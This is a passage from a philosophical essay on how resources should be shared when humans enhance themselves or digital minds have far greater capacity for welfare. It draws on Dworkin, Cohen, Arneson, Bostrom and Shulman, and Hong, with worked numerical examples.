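If officials give more to people with greater capacity, some people will acquire capacity in order to get more. Suppose Tom still loses 5 units by having the treatment, but it raises his gain from the grant from 10 to only 13. He then gets the grant instead of Vera, who would gain 12. Subtracting the 5 units, he is 8 units better off than if he had done nothing, so he has good reason to have the treatment. But the total gain is also 8, and it would have been 12 if he had skipped the treatment and Vera had got the grant.

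In general, let A be what the rival would gain, B what the treated person would gain and c the cost of the treatment. As long as B is larger than c, the treatment pays for the person who has it whenever

B > A

but it adds to total welfare only when

B > A + c

The difference arises because Tom takes no account of what Vera loses. With these numbers, a treatment that raises his gain to anything between 12 and 17 is good for him and bad overall. One that raises it to 30 is good overall too, because 30 − 5 is 25, more than twice what Vera would have gained. A maximiser therefore has no objection to people enhancing themselves for money as such. If Tom's extra joy is real, his motive doesn't spoil it. (An expensive taste that makes him need more without making him gain more would earn him nothing.)

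Creators would face similar incentives. If a government sent money to super-beneficiaries, at least the companies that could sell them hardware or control their spending would have a commercial reason to build them. Some of the experts surveyed by Caviola and Saad thought such a reason was missing.

### Judging outcomes and choosing rules

Maximisers can answer that they judge outcomes by adding up everyone's welfare, wherever anyone's capacity came from, but choose a public rule by comparing what would happen if people knew about each rule and responded to it. The best rule may well take account of origins, or ignore capacity altogether.

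Utilitarians have long reasoned this way. Guidi reports that Bentham gave more weight to greater happiness but advised starting from the assumption that everyone has the same capacity for it. Bentham thought nobody could measure the differences reliably, and that this assumption would be at least as close to the truth as any other general one. He accepted that it might be false in particular cases, as long as lawmakers could use it with less inconvenience than the alternatives. Sen's utilitarian similarly counts Carla's work because of its effect on incentives.

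Like Page's similar presumption, Bentham's is harder to defend for digital minds. But incentives could justify a rule even when everyone knows how minds differ. Bostrom and Shulman suggest that a state might give copies produced by illegal mass-replication less political power than similar minds of a different origin, partly to discourage people from making more of them, even though both would have the same moral status. Bostrom and Yudkowsky argue more broadly that familiar rules, such as leaving people free to decide how many children to have, depend on facts about human life and may need to change for minds that reproduce differently. They warn against mistaking such mid-level principles for fundamental moral truths.

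A good rule for the city's grant would subtract the cost of a treatment from the benefit it makes possible. If the treatment raises Tom's gain to 13, he scores 8 and Vera gets the grant. If it raises his gain to 30, he scores 25 and gets the grant himself. If he knew the rule in advance, he would have the treatment to get the grant only when doing so increased the total. A cruder rule that ignored all cultivated capacity would save 4 units in the first case but lose 13 in the second. Which rule is better in practice depends on how common the two cases are and how much officials can find out.

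I think the maximiser is still applying the view that capacity counts whatever its origin, even though Tom scores lower than a person born with the same capacity would. The maximiser scores Tom lower only because doing so leads to more welfare, and counts his welfare in full when choosing the rule.

The reply has a drawback. Suppose Tom ignores the rule and has the weaker treatment anyway. Giving him the grant would now produce 13 units of welfare, and giving it to Vera only 12. An official who always makes an exception in such cases doesn't really have a rule, and future applicants will notice, but one who never does will sometimes knowingly choose less welfare. The maximiser can defend refusing Tom on the grounds that giving him the grant would encourage others to do the same, but not on the grounds that his claim was weaker than Vera's.

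That defence also fails when the decision can't encourage anyone else to do the same. Suppose the clinic has closed for good, so nobody else can get the treatment, and nobody will ever learn how the city made its decision. The maximiser must then give Tom the grant, even if he had the treatment only to take the grant from Vera. Someone who thinks people shouldn't profit at a neighbour's expense from needs or capacities they chose to acquire would still refuse him.

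## The view that chosen capacity earns no extra claim

Anyone who would still refuse Tom the grant when the refusal can't discourage anybody else needs a principle about choice itself. Since 1981, political philosophers have argued about a closely related principle concerning expensive tastes, which are preferences that make people need more resources than others to be equally well off. Most of these philosophers say that if someone acquires an expensive taste on purpose, others should not help pay for it, at least for some tastes. They disagree about the reason, and not every reason applies to people who raise their own capacity for welfare.

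### Louis and the plovers' eggs

Dworkin argued against equality of welfare with the case of Louis. Cohen (1989), in *On the Currency of Egalitarian Justice*, describes how Louis trains himself to need ancient claret and plovers' eggs to reach an ordinary level of welfare. Equality of welfare then requires everyone else to give up some money to bring him back to their level. An egalitarian need not think badly of Louis for changing his tastes, but it seems wrong that he can make other people pay for them.

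Knight (2009), in *Egalitarian Justice and Valuational Judgment*, gives a similar case with numbers. Harry gets 10 units of welfare from a £2 hamburger, while Steve gets 10 from a £10 steak. Steve used to share Harry's taste and deliberately replaced it. Each has £10, so if they can buy food in any quantity and never tire of it, Harry can have 50 units and Steve only 10. To make them equally well off, a welfare egalitarian would have to move about £6.67 from Harry to Steve, leaving each with about 16.7 units. Before Steve changed his taste, each could have had 50.

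Steve has therefore reduced his own welfare as much as Harry's. In a large society he would hardly notice his share of the loss, but he still wouldn't gain. Kaplow (2006), in *Choosing Expensive Tastes*, points out that even a system that fully equalised welfare would only make people indifferent to acquiring such tastes. Any other system would give them a reason to avoid them.

Louis must have some other motive, and Dworkin says he is trying to make his life better in some way. According to Knight, Dworkin thought Louis's claim was, if anything, less appealing than that of someone who tries an expensive pleasure on a whim and gets hooked, because Louis acted so deliberately in his own interests.

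### Holding people to their choices

Arneson (1989), in *Equality and Equal Opportunity for Welfare*, thought Dworkin went too far in abandoning welfare. He kept welfare as the measure but argued that people should have equal opportunities for it rather than equal amounts. By welfare he meant the satisfaction of the self-interested preferences a person would have after careful, well-informed reflection.

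In Arneson's account, everyone faces a tree of possible decisions at the start of adulthood. Each path through the tree is a possible life with a certain expected welfare. Opportunities are equal when everyone's most prudent path has the same expected welfare, everyone's second-best path does too, and so on. If someone then takes a worse path, others owe them nothing for the difference. Arneson gives examples of people who need not have done anything wrong: one gambles and loses, one gives up their own interests to save the whales, and one cultivates an expensive preference.

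People also differ in how well they can work out the prudent path and stick to it, so Arneson would compensate those with poor judgement or weak willpower by giving them better options. In a 1995 postscript, he explained that we should compare the lives people would have if they were as prudent as one could reasonably expect them to be.

Cohen agreed that choice was central but thought welfare was too narrow a measure. Egalitarians would give Tiny Tim a wheelchair however happy he was. They would also pay for medicine for a man who lacks no physical ability but suffers severe pain after moving his arms. Cohen therefore proposed equal access to "advantage", which covers both resources and welfare.

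His test is whether a person could have avoided a disadvantage or could overcome it now. People who could have avoided it have no claim to compensation. Those who could not, but can overcome it now, may ask for help to do so. They can expect compensation instead only if compensation would cost less.

The test separates Louis from Paul, who loves photography but cannot afford it. Paul's neighbour Fred loves fishing, which is cheap. Paul hates fishing and could not have helped it, so Cohen would subsidise Paul's photography. Dworkin would subsidise neither Paul nor Louis. Cohen would refuse only Louis, and he doesn't criticise him. He thinks Louis may cultivate whatever tastes he likes, but that it is "nobody else's business to pick up the tab".

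Cohen later clarified that people have to be responsible for the expense of a taste, not merely for having it. Knight illustrates this with a case in which steak and hamburgers both cost £2 when Steve changed his taste, and he couldn't have foreseen that steak's price would rise. Steve would then have chosen to love steak, but not to need more money than Harry.

### Whether conviction is an excuse

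Dworkin replied to Cohen in *Sovereign Virtue* (2000). *The Resources of Liberal Equality* (Clayton 2000) sets out two replies, one of which is that Cohen's view collapses into equality of welfare. Louis chose to cultivate his taste, but he did so because of deeper convictions about how to live that he didn't choose. If unchosen causes excuse people, they excuse everyone, including Louis, who would then be entitled to his eggs.

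Arneson had already accepted a version of this, conceding that if everything people do has prior causes, and that rules out responsibility, equal opportunity for welfare is the same as equality of welfare. But Holtug (2015), in *Welfare Luck Egalitarianism and Expensive Tastes*, argues that Dworkin has not shown that the view collapses or that it depends on a faulty account of luck. This seems right, because responsibility can come in degrees. Cohen suggests that the more relevant information people had when they chose, the less they can complain about the result. Someone who knew the price and had easy alternatives can be more responsible than someone who did not, even if neither chose their deepest values.

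Dworkin's more basic reply is that it doesn't matter whether people chose their tastes. Someone who finds Mozart more intriguing than hip-hop doesn't regard this conviction as bad luck, and it would be bizarre for them to ask for compensation. The case is different for someone who finds tap water unbearable, sees no good reason for this and wishes it would stop, because the taste gets in the way of the life they want. Clayton extends this to comparisons between people, arguing that you can claim to be worse off than someone else only if you think so yourself, judging by what you value. Suppose Michael and David both love football, and Michael then develops a taste for cricket, which costs more and leaves him with less welfare. If he thinks his life is now better than David's, it is hard to see how he could ask David for money.

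In *Expensive Taste Rides Again* (2004), Cohen drew the opposite conclusion from the same fact. As Knight explains, Cohen now distinguished brute tastes, such as his own liking for Diet Coke, from tastes that express a judgement of value. If people cultivate a taste because they think its object is worth caring about, Cohen thought it unreasonable to expect them to hold back because of the cost. He thought others should help them, even though they chose the taste. He hinted that he would still refuse help to snobs and to people who gamble on being able to afford their tastes.

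Knight argues that this concession leaves Cohen able to refuse compensation to almost nobody. Someone might try a drink because he thinks he ought to find out how it tastes, or because he believes in choosing his orders by rolling dice. He has no prior view about the drink, but he could avoid acquiring the taste only by acting against some other judgement. If that is too much to ask, nearly every chosen taste qualifies for compensation, and Cohen's position is again close to equality of welfare. If it isn't, Cohen needs to explain why judgements about the drink excuse people and other judgements do not.

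Knight proposes that a value judgement may reduce a person's responsibility for the taste that results from it. The harder and more painful it would have been to act against the judgement, the less responsible the person is. Knight leaves open whether judgements have this effect. His version seems better than Cohen's because it can treat a lifelong vocation differently from a mild fondness for the theatre.

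### From tastes to capacities

Like Louis, people who raise their own capacity for welfare can leave less for others through their choice. This happens if a society gives larger shares to those who gain more, as in the town that shared its budget with a digital mind. Cohen quotes Will Kymlicka's remark that it is unjust to demand that someone else pay for the costs of my choices. A town that accepted this could keep counting everyone at their original capacity, and the neighbours would lose nothing.

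But Louis needs more money to reach the same level of welfare, while a super-beneficiary gains more welfare from each unit of resources. Equality of welfare therefore favours Louis, and welfare maximisation favours the super-beneficiary. If Steve and Harry have £20 to share, equality of welfare gives Steve almost £17, but welfare maximisation gives Harry all of it. Kaplow notes that if an expensive taste lowers the marginal utility of money, a utilitarian system gives its holder less, so the taste is doubly unattractive. If Steve had instead trained himself to get far more welfare than Harry from every pound, he would have lost money under equality of welfare and gained it under maximisation.

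People also have a stronger motive to enhance themselves than to cultivate expensive tastes. Cultivating an expensive taste is a poor way to get ahead, even where others compensate for it, but under maximisation, people who make themselves gain more from each extra dollar can both enjoy their old income more and receive a larger one. A maximising society therefore has better reason to worry about deliberate enhancement than a welfare egalitarian has to worry about Louis.

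Refusing extra money is also less harsh in the case of enhancement. If the others refuse Louis, he is worse off than they are, whereas someone whose treatment has increased the welfare they get from every dollar is still better off than before, even without extra money.

But Arneson's and Cohen's principles don't directly imply that chosen capacity should count for less. They specify which disadvantages deserve compensation, and a greater capacity for welfare is not a disadvantage. The closest case in Cohen is Jude, who began with such modest desires that he needed far less money than other people. After reading Hemingway he cultivated a love of bullfighting, which raised his needs, though not to the usual level. Cohen sees no injustice in giving Jude enough to travel to Spain. But he also thinks it reasonable to give Jude somewhat less than the normal income, because Jude is so good at getting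 welfare from resources.

If that is right, a super-beneficiary should expect a deduction, whether or not anyone chose its capacity. A discount for chosen capacity makes a difference only if larger benefits normally support stronger claims but people can't strengthen their claims by choosing to benefit more. The first part of this mixed view comes from the maximiser and the second from the critics of Louis.

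### Who pays for the discount

Suppose a human and a digital mind split $1 million a year in proportion to *a*, the welfare each gains from doubling their resources, as in the earlier logarithmic case. The digital mind's *a* is 1,000. Enhancement raises the human's *a* from 1 to 10.

| What counts | Human counted at | Digital mind counted at | Human's income | Digital mind's income |
|---|---|---|---|---|
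| Capacity before the human enhances | 1 | 1,000 | $999 | $999,001 |
| Current capacity after enhancement | 10 | 1,000 | $9,901 | $990,099 |
| Capacity before the claimant's own choice | 1 | 1,000 | $999 | $999,001 |
| Both at the ordinary human level | 1 | 1 | $500,000 | $500,000 |

If current capacity counts, the human's choice to enhance costs the digital mind $8,902. If only capacity before the choice counts, the human's income stays at $999, though the human still gains ten times as much as before from each doubling of income.

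Awkwardly, the discount applies to the human but not to the digital mind, whose designers chose its capacity for it. A mind built at 1,000 keeps 99.9% of the budget, but if it had started at 1 and upgraded itself to 1,000, the discount would return it to 1 and give it half. Designers can therefore secure a strong claim for a mind by giving it its full capacity before they switch it on.

The obvious fix is to count the maker's choice as well, but it isn't clear what capacity a designed mind had before anyone chose it. If it was zero, because the mind didn't exist, the mind would get nothing, which would be absurd for a being with the same moral status as a human. The last row of the table uses the ordinary human level instead. This increases the human's income about 500-fold, so the choice of starting point matters far more than anything the human did.

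The digital mind could object that it is now paying for a choice it had no part in, which Cohen's test was meant to prevent. Dworkin, as Clayton explains, distinguishes causal responsibility, which concerns who brought a situation about, from consequential responsibility, which concerns who should bear its costs. If makers have to provide for the beings they create, as Bostrom proposes, they would owe the mind the $499,001 a year it loses under the repaired rule.

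If they can't pay, the mind's complaint is still weaker than it sounds. With $500,000 and its enormous capacity, it would be far better off than the human. It can complain that it gets less than an equally capable being that nobody designed, but not that others have left it badly off. Someone who cares mainly about how well off people are may therefore accept the repaired rule, but they would no longer be holding claimants responsible only for their own choices.

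Another approach is to compare claims without asking where capacity came from. Cohen discusses Thomas Scanlon's view that the strength of a claim depends on how urgent an interest is from an objective point of view, not on how strongly its owner feels. A man might go without a decent diet to build a monument to his god, but that doesn't give others as much reason to help with the monument as to help him eat. Similarly, a human's need for food could take priority over giving another $1,000 to a digital mind that already has $99,000, however much joy the money would buy.

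Scanlon's approach avoids the awkward result, but it doesn't explain why Tom's choice bothers people. Cohen imagines two people with the same expensive interest, which neither can give up. One took it up knowing exactly what it would cost, and the other acquired it unknowingly. He thinks the second person has a better claim to help as a matter of justice. Anyone who agrees will want to give chosen capacity somewhat less weight, even if urgent needs come first.

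### Enhancing out of conviction

Many people want greater capacities for reasons that Cohen came to accept as an excuse. Someone might expand their ability to enjoy music because they think music is one of the best things in life. If we can't reasonably expect people to give up tastes that express such judgements, it may seem that we can't discount capacities that express them either.

But the excuse does not fit the music lover well. Cohen worried about people who must choose between giving up something they deeply value and being worse off than others. The music lover faces no such choice, because they can have the treatment, keep their old income and enjoy their life more. The excuse would apply only if the new capacity were useless, or even painful, without more money to exercise it. Cohen's concession therefore weakens the case for discounting chosen capacity less than it weakens his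 own case for refusing Louis's claim.

One could still follow Knight and adjust the discount to the person's degree of responsibility. If someone whose *a* went from 1 to 10 were half responsible for the increase, we might count their *a* as 5.5. In the million-dollar example, they would then get about $5,470 a year, compared with $999 under the full discount and $9,901 with no discount. But nobody has a good way to measure how responsible someone is for such an increase.

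Under Clayton's comparative test, by contrast, greater capacity would earn nothing extra, whatever its origin. Neither an enhanced human nor a contented digital mind would want to trade places with an ordinary person, so neither could claim to be worse off. Ordinary people who would gladly have the digital mind's capacity could claim to be disadvantaged, including what Dworkin calls "buzz addicts", who value pleasure whatever its source. People who dislike the idea of enhancement and wouldn't trade places could not make that claim. Dworkin would settle shares through an imagined auction and insurance market.

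### Parents, latecomers and patients

Suppose a mother raises her *a* from 1 to 10 with a treatment at thirty and selects an embryo so that her daughter has the same capacity from birth. If they share a million dollars with the digital mind, and only self-chosen capacity is discounted, the daughter gets $9,891 and the mother $989. That seems right for the daughter. Cohen says people are not responsible for what others instilled in them, such as religion, which usually comes with upbringing, as language does.

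The result is harder to defend as a policy, because it gives families an incentive to enhance their children rather than themselves. Charging the parents would weaken that incentive, but reducing the daughter's share would hold her responsible for what they did.

The other half of Cohen's test is whether a person could overcome a disadvantage now. Even if the daughter could reverse the change without expense or effort, it would ask too much of her to take away the extra money because she chooses to keep her capacity. Losing an expensive taste can leave someone just as happy as before and with lower bills, but the daughter would have to give up some of her ability to enjoy life. A discount for chosen capacity should therefore depend only on how people acquired it, not on whether they have kept it.

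Someone might enhance only because others did so first. Ines and Ruth share $100,000 in proportion to *a*. Both start with *a* = 1, so each gets $50,000. If Ines raises hers to 10 and her new capacity counts, Ruth's income falls to $9,091. Ruth can get back to $50,000 by raising hers to 10 too. She would be choosing to enhance, but only to recover the income she lost because of Ines's choice.

If the discount had applied to Ines, Ruth would have kept her $50,000 and had nothing to recover. So Ruth needs an excuse only if Ines's capacity counts in full, perhaps because Ines got it from her parents. The strength of that excuse depends partly on what we can reasonably expect of Ruth, as in Arneson's standard of prudence. Few people would expect her to stay as she is if $9,091 is too little to live on. If it is enough for a decent life, her choice is freer and the case for discounting the capacity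 she gains is stronger.

Dworkin's account of regret supports Ruth as more people enhance. He thought nobody could reasonably regret not having the lifespan of Methuselah, but people could reasonably regret lacking the powers or lifespan that most people have. Once most of her neighbours have an *a* of 10, Ruth can reasonably regret having an *a* of 1 in a way that the first person to enhance could not.

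A rule could therefore count defensive enhancement up to the level the person is trying to match. Ruth would count at 10 even if she enhanced herself to 20. This looks fair among humans, but a human who shares a budget with a digital mind at 1,000 could use the same excuse up to 1,000. Nearly every human enhancement would then qualify as defensive, and the exception would remove most of the discount. One could limit the exception to matching other humans, but would then have to explain why losing income to a digital mind is easier to bear than losing it to a neighbour.

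Because these theories make claims depend on choice, they give much more protection to people who cannot enhance themselves than to people who refuse to. Suppose a safe and free treatment is available to everyone at eighteen. On Arneson's view, someone who declines it and has less welfare as a result is like a person who devotes their life to saving the whales, and has no claim to compensation. If the treatment is expensive, Cohen's test suggests that society should help those who want it, unless compensating them would be cheaper.

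The last case is Miriam, a patient whose severe depression has reduced her *a* from 1 to 0.2. The only effective treatment cures her but, as a side effect, raises *a* to 10. A rule that counted her capacity just before the choice, 0.2, would give her about $200 of the million dollars, as if she were still ill. Counting her at 1 would avoid that, but it would still treat the side effect as something she chose.

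She agreed to the treatment, and her doctor may have told her about the side effect. But she could have avoided the extra capacity only by staying ill, which nobody could reasonably ask of her. Her capacity should therefore count in full, even though someone who bought the treatment to get a larger income would have the same capacity. If a second treatment would have cured her equally well without the side effect, then by choosing the first she would have chosen the increase from 1 to 10 as well as the cure, and the discount could apply to that increase.

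Foresight can matter even for people who were never ill. Suppose Miriam's brother had the same treatment, for pleasure, ten years before his government began to give larger shares to people with greater capacity. He chose the capacity, but he couldn't have known that it would cost anyone else money. He is like Steve in the version where steak was still cheap. On the principle that people lose the extra claim only if they are responsible for the expense as well as the taste, his capacity should count in full too.

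## The case for fixing shares before anyone enhances

Officials who want to discount chosen capacity have to find out who chose what, and whether they could have foreseen the harm to others. They could avoid these questions by setting everyone's share in advance and keeping it the same no matter how much its owner later gains from it. Tom could still have his treatment, but he would pay for it out of his own share and get nothing extra afterwards.

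Fixing shares first improves Tom's incentives. Suppose his share brings him 10 units of welfare. A treatment would raise that to 13, but undergoing it would lower his welfare by 5. He would end up with 8, so he declines. If the treatment raised it to 30 instead, he would end up with 25, so he would accept. Since his choice takes nothing from Vera, he has the treatment exactly when it adds to total welfare. Without fixed shares, he had reason to accept the weaker treatment too, because a greater capacity for welfare could win him Vera's grant.

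The drawback of fixed shares is that resources stay where they are even when they would do far more good elsewhere. If a digital mind gets 1,000 units of welfare from every dollar and a human gets 1, splitting a budget equally produces only about half as much welfare as giving it all to the digital mind. People with small shares may also be unable to afford an enhancement that is well worth having. A bank will lend for a degree because it raises income, but a treatment that only makes someone happier gives them no extra income to repay a loan.

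### A slice for humanity

Shulman and Bostrom compare three policies: (A) humans get everything, (B) super-beneficiaries get everything, and (C) super-beneficiaries get 99.99% and humans get 0.01%. C is about 99.99% as good as B to someone who wants the greatest total welfare. They think C may also be at least 90% as good as A from an ordinary human point of view, because digital minds could make the world astronomically rich. If total wealth grew a millionfold, 0.01% of it would be a hundred times everything humans own today.

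They argue that people who can't be sure which side is right, or which will win, should prefer C to a gamble between A and B, though they don't claim that C is exactly what morality requires.

The estimate for humans relies on satiety. Someone who already has a hundred times today's wealth may have little use for ten thousand times more. But if enhancement made human welfare rise in proportion to resources, C would be only 0.01% as good as A for humans. Enhancement could therefore make humans bitterly resent a compromise that would otherwise suit nearly everyone, which is a reason to agree on it before anyone enhances.

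Bostrom and Shulman suggest three minimum levels, and think the case for each is plausible but weaker than for the one before. First, everyone should have access to a fantastically good life. Second, everyone should have at least one quadrillionth of the resources in the accessible universe, assuming no extraterrestrials have a claim to them. Third, existing humanity should control a significant fraction of the total, such as 10%, spread broadly among people. For eight billion people, a quadrillionth each adds up to 0.0008% of the total, less than a tenth of the 0.01% share in C, while 10% is a thousand times that share. If welfare is proportional to resources and digital minds are a thousand times as efficient at producing it, reserving 0.01% of resources for humans lowers total welfare about 0.01% below its maximum, and reserving 10% lowers it about 10%.

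These minimums affect incentives differently. Guaranteeing everyone a fantastically good life would entitle people to more resources if they became harder to satisfy, as with expensive tastes. If 10% is reserved for humanity, humans can't gain resources from digital minds by enhancing themselves, but they can still gain them from each other if they divide the 10% by capacity. Giving each person a quadrillionth prevents both. However, an upload who made a million copies of herself could then claim a million times as much, if every copy counted.

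A minimum is also safer for humans than an exact split like C. When welfare is ln(e·x), a welfare maximiser divides a budget equally between one human and one digital mind, so fixing the human's share at 0.01% would leave the human much worse off.

Keeping a share may be harder than agreeing on it. Bostrom and Shulman point out that if wars, revolutions and expropriations continue at their historical rate but on digital timescales, a human would have to live through an implausible number of them. If owners lost their property once a century and society then sped up a thousandfold, they would lose it ten times a year. One possible safeguard is a "treaty bot", an AI built to enforce an agreement permanently. The more skilled side might hide a flaw in the bot, so the less skilled side could design it and the more skilled side could inspect it. This works only if the less skilled side can build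 a good enough bot. Shulman and Bostrom also suggest creating a large majority of digital minds that want to preserve the arrangement.

### Equal tokens and hypothetical insurance

The father in Dworkin's example could leave each child the same sum without asking how much any of them would enjoy it. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Distributive Justice* describes how Dworkin extended the idea to a whole society. Shipwrecked people on an uninhabited island want to divide its plentiful resources so that nobody prefers anyone else's bundle to their own, a condition Dworkin calls the envy test. Some unfair divisions pass this test, so he adds an auction. Everyone gets the same number of tokens, and an auctioneer divides the resources into lots and adjusts their prices until each lot has exactly one buyer.

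A mind with a greater capacity for welfare gets no extra tokens. A digital mind might get a thousand times as much joy as a human from a sunny patch of ground, but it has to outbid the human for it, and both have the same number of tokens.

The auction removes the incentive to enhance in order to get a bigger budget, but one person's enhancement can still harm others through prices. Dworkin, as quoted by the free-market site Mises Wire, measures the resources devoted to someone's life by how important those resources are to other people. Suppose two survivors have 100 tokens each, and the island has 100 plots of land and a pile of shells. One wants only land and the other only shells, so the first gets every plot. If a treatment before the auction makes the shell collector want only land too, each of them gets 50 plots. Her treatment halves her neighbour's land, although she has no more tokens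 than before. Dworkin would accept this because she pays the same price as anyone else.

Equal tokens are not enough if some people arrive blind or ill. Clayton (2002) explains in *Liberal Equality and Ethics* that Dworkin wants to equalise impersonal resources, such as land and wealth, and to compensate people for deficits in their personal resources. He sets the compensation by imagining an insurance market. Someone born blind could never insure against blindness, so Dworkin asks how much cover the average person would have bought if everyone had faced the same known risk. The state then collects the premiums through taxes and pays the compensation to people who are blind.

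Williams and Otsuka debate this insurance device in *Equality, Ambition and Insurance*. Williams thinks it may solve a problem for the priority view, which has trouble explaining how much the better off should give up without relying heavily on bare judgement. Insurance offers a limit, since people would not have paid unlimited premiums.

Could people insure against lacking a digital mind's capacity? Suppose someone has an equal chance of turning out to be the human or the digital mind, and welfare is a straight line. Using the same symbols as before, their expected welfare is

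½·h·x + ½·d·(R − x)

The buyer's expected welfare is half of total welfare, so a buyer who wanted to maximize it would choose a policy that gave the digital mind everything and the human nothing. The insurance would harm the person it was supposed to protect, and the money would again go to whoever had the greater capacity to benefit from it.

The economist John Roemer found that this kind of trouble is hard to avoid. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, he set four weak requirements for Dworkin's scheme:

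- No alternative should make everyone better off.
- Extra resources should make nobody worse off.
- People with the same preferences and abilities should get the same resources.
- The scheme should not damage those it is meant to help.

He showed that no scheme in Dworkin's framework meets all four.

Dworkin's own buyers insure against particular misfortunes, up to a level they choose, rather than maximising expected welfare. They would probably pay for cover that treats severe depression, so Miriam would get her cure, but they might not pay for cover that makes ordinary people ten times as happy. A supporter of fixed shares could accept this limited insurance, but would need to draw a line between illness and ordinary capacity, and that line may move as more people enhance.

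### Limits on copying

Fixed shares prevent people from getting more by raising their capacity, but people might still get more by becoming several people. Shulman and Bostrom ask what would happen if humans could produce a baby every few minutes by pouring garden debris into a reactor. Societies would probably restrict reproduction, perhaps by requiring parents to post a bond large enough to meet the child's needs or by issuing a limited number of permits. If people could duplicate themselves, they might have to share their vote with their copies.

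Sharing a vote is the closest of these to a fixed share. If someone with one vote makes nine copies, each of the ten has a tenth of a vote. If income worked the same way, an upload with a $20,000 stipend who made 999 copies would have to split it a thousand ways, and each would get $20, just enough for a digital mind to live on in the basic-income example. Copying would bring no extra money or influence. People who enhance themselves without making copies would still have a whole vote and a whole stipend.

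Anyone who enhances their capacity could also have to post a bond, but the bond would work only by cancelling the reward for enhancing. In the earlier million-dollar example, a human who raised *a* from 1 to 10 cost the digital mind $8,902 a year. At 5% interest, a bond of about $178,000 would cover that loss and leave both with the same net income as before. Fixing their shares would do the same without a bond. A bond for making a copy may be too small if it covers only living costs. At 5%, $400 would support a digital mind that needs $20 a year, but if the new mind could also claim an equal part of a basic income, everyone else would still lose money.

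Quotas are harder to justify for enhancement than for copying. A limit on copying prevents new claims on resources, though it also prevents whatever good lives the extra copies would have had. A limit on enhancement would stop existing people from improving their own lives, even if they asked for no extra resources. It would also have little purpose if shares were already fixed.

Reducing the political power of illegal copies, as Bostrom and Shulman suggest, penalises minds for how somebody else made them. Doing the same to adults who had an illegal treatment would be fairer in one respect, because they broke the rule themselves. But an enhanced adult still has only one vote, so taking part of it away would only punish them and would not correct any imbalance in voting power.

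### Equal say and bargaining power

Another way to keep a greater capacity for welfare from bringing a larger share is to put everyone's preferences on the same scale before adding them up. One method scores each agent's worst option as 0 and best as 1. Suppose a human would get 100 units of welfare from the whole budget and a digital mind would get 100,000. After normalisation, having the whole budget counts as 1 for each. If the human's welfare at every income becomes ten times greater, the human's normalised scores stay the same.

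When both agents' welfare follows a square-root curve, this leads to equal shares. If the digital mind actually gains a thousand times as much from any given amount, equal shares produce about 29% less welfare than the best division. But an agent can still win a larger share by changing the shape of its curve. If the digital mind's welfare becomes a straight line while the human's remains a square root, the human's share of the budget, x, is whatever makes

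√x + (1 − x)

as large as possible. This is one quarter, so the digital mind has gone from half of the budget to three quarters by losing its satiety. Normalisation therefore removes the incentive to want everything more strongly, but not the incentive to become insatiable. Nor does it discourage copying, since each copy would get its own equal say.

Shulman and Bostrom find three faults with normalising preferences. It gives a simple thermostat as much weight as a complex mind, and it ignores the emotions that seem to make some desires stronger than others. Powerful agents may also refuse to cooperate on these terms, because they get no more weight than agents with no power, even if they could do much better on their own.

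Bargaining would deal with that third fault. Suppose a human and a digital mind can share $1 million if they cooperate. Without a deal, the human could secure $100,000 and the digital mind $300,000. If they split the remaining $600,000 equally, the human gets $400,000 and the digital mind $600,000. Making the human happier doesn't change this split, but if the human becomes clever or dangerous enough to secure $200,000 without a deal, their share rises to $450,000. Bargaining therefore rewards greater power instead of greater capacity for welfare. If the digital mind gets a thousand times as much welfare from every dollar, the first split also produces about 40% less total welfare than giving the digital mind all the money.

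Shulman and Bostrom think this comes perilously close to "might makes right". It also gives no guidance to people who want to help the vulnerable, including those with nothing to bargain with. Humans in particular should worry about this objection. They have almost all the power now and could use it to demand a large share, but if digital minds later became much stronger, the same principle would entitle them to take that share away. A promise made while humans were strong would protect them later only if there were some reason to keep promises to the weak, and a theory based purely on power provides no such reason.

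### Priority for groups

In *Group prioritarianism*, Hong (2024) looks for a theory that values only welfare and still gives humanity some resources. Suppose the resources that support one happy human could support ten super-beneficiaries, each with a hundred times that human's welfare. Replacing the human with the ten would multiply total welfare by a thousand. The ordinary priority view would also count this as an improvement. If the human's welfare is 1 and each person's contribution is the square root of their welfare, the human contributes 1 and the ten super-beneficiaries contribute 10·√100, or 100. If every such replacement makes the world better, the best world contains no humans.

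Hong avoids this by applying the priority view to groups. Add up the welfare in each group, apply a curve that rises ever more slowly, and then add the results. Let humans get x% of resources and super-beneficiaries y%, with x + y = 100. At a thousandfold gap in efficiency, the square-root version maximises

√x + √(1000·y)

This has the same form as the earlier square-root sum for the priority view, with groups in place of individuals, so the best division is again y = 1000·x. Humans get 1/1,001 of all resources, or about 0.1%. If the gap were ten-thousandfold, they would get about 0.01%. Hong notes that this matches Shulman and Bostrom's compromise, but the match doesn't provide much independent support, since a different curve would give a different number.

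With a logarithmic curve, the gap in efficiency only adds a constant to the sum, as in the earlier ln(e·x) case, so each group gets half. Only this version fixes humanity's share. If all humans became ten times as efficient, their share would grow to about 1% under a square-root curve but stay at half under a logarithmic one. However, if welfare is proportional to resources, giving humans half loses about half of the greatest possible total welfare, compared with about 0.1% if they get 0.1%.

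Fixing humanity's share doesn't fix the share of any particular human. Suppose 100 people and one digital mind share $1 million under the logarithmic version. The human group gets $500,000, which its members divide equally. One of them then becomes ten times as efficient, and each group sends its money wherever it adds most to the group's total welfare. The result depends on which group the enhanced person belongs to:

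| Group of the enhanced person | Enhanced person's income | Income of each of the other 99 |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody has enhanced yet | $5,000 | $5,000 |
| Humans | $500,000 | $0 |
| Digital minds | $0 | $5,051 |
| A new group of one | $333,333 | $3,367 |

If the enhanced person counts as human, they are the most efficient human and get the whole human share. If they are grouped with the digital mind, which is far more efficient, they get nothing, and if they form their own group, they get a third of everything. Hong also allows for a priority view within groups. Under that view, with a square-root curve, an enhanced person who still counted as human would get about $45,900 and the others about $4,590 each, which is less harsh but still rewards enhancement.

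Hong's criteria could place an enhanced human in either group. Hong suggests that a grouping matters when it helps to explain vast differences in welfare. By that test, a human who had become a thousand times as efficient would seem to belong with the digital minds. But Hong also recognises groups for other reasons, such as Cantonese speakers in China, and would give some priority to a human minority living among AIs that were no better off. An enhanced person who kept their human family, language and way of life might therefore stay in the human group.

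Hong rejects a "minority of one" as a bad-faith claim, which rules out the last row of the table. A few million enhanced people with their own way of life would be harder to dismiss. Hong also argues that identifying the relevant groups requires judgements about how resources should move between them. People who disagree about what enhanced humans deserve will therefore disagree about how to group them, and the theory can't resolve that disagreement.

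### Starting points and newcomers

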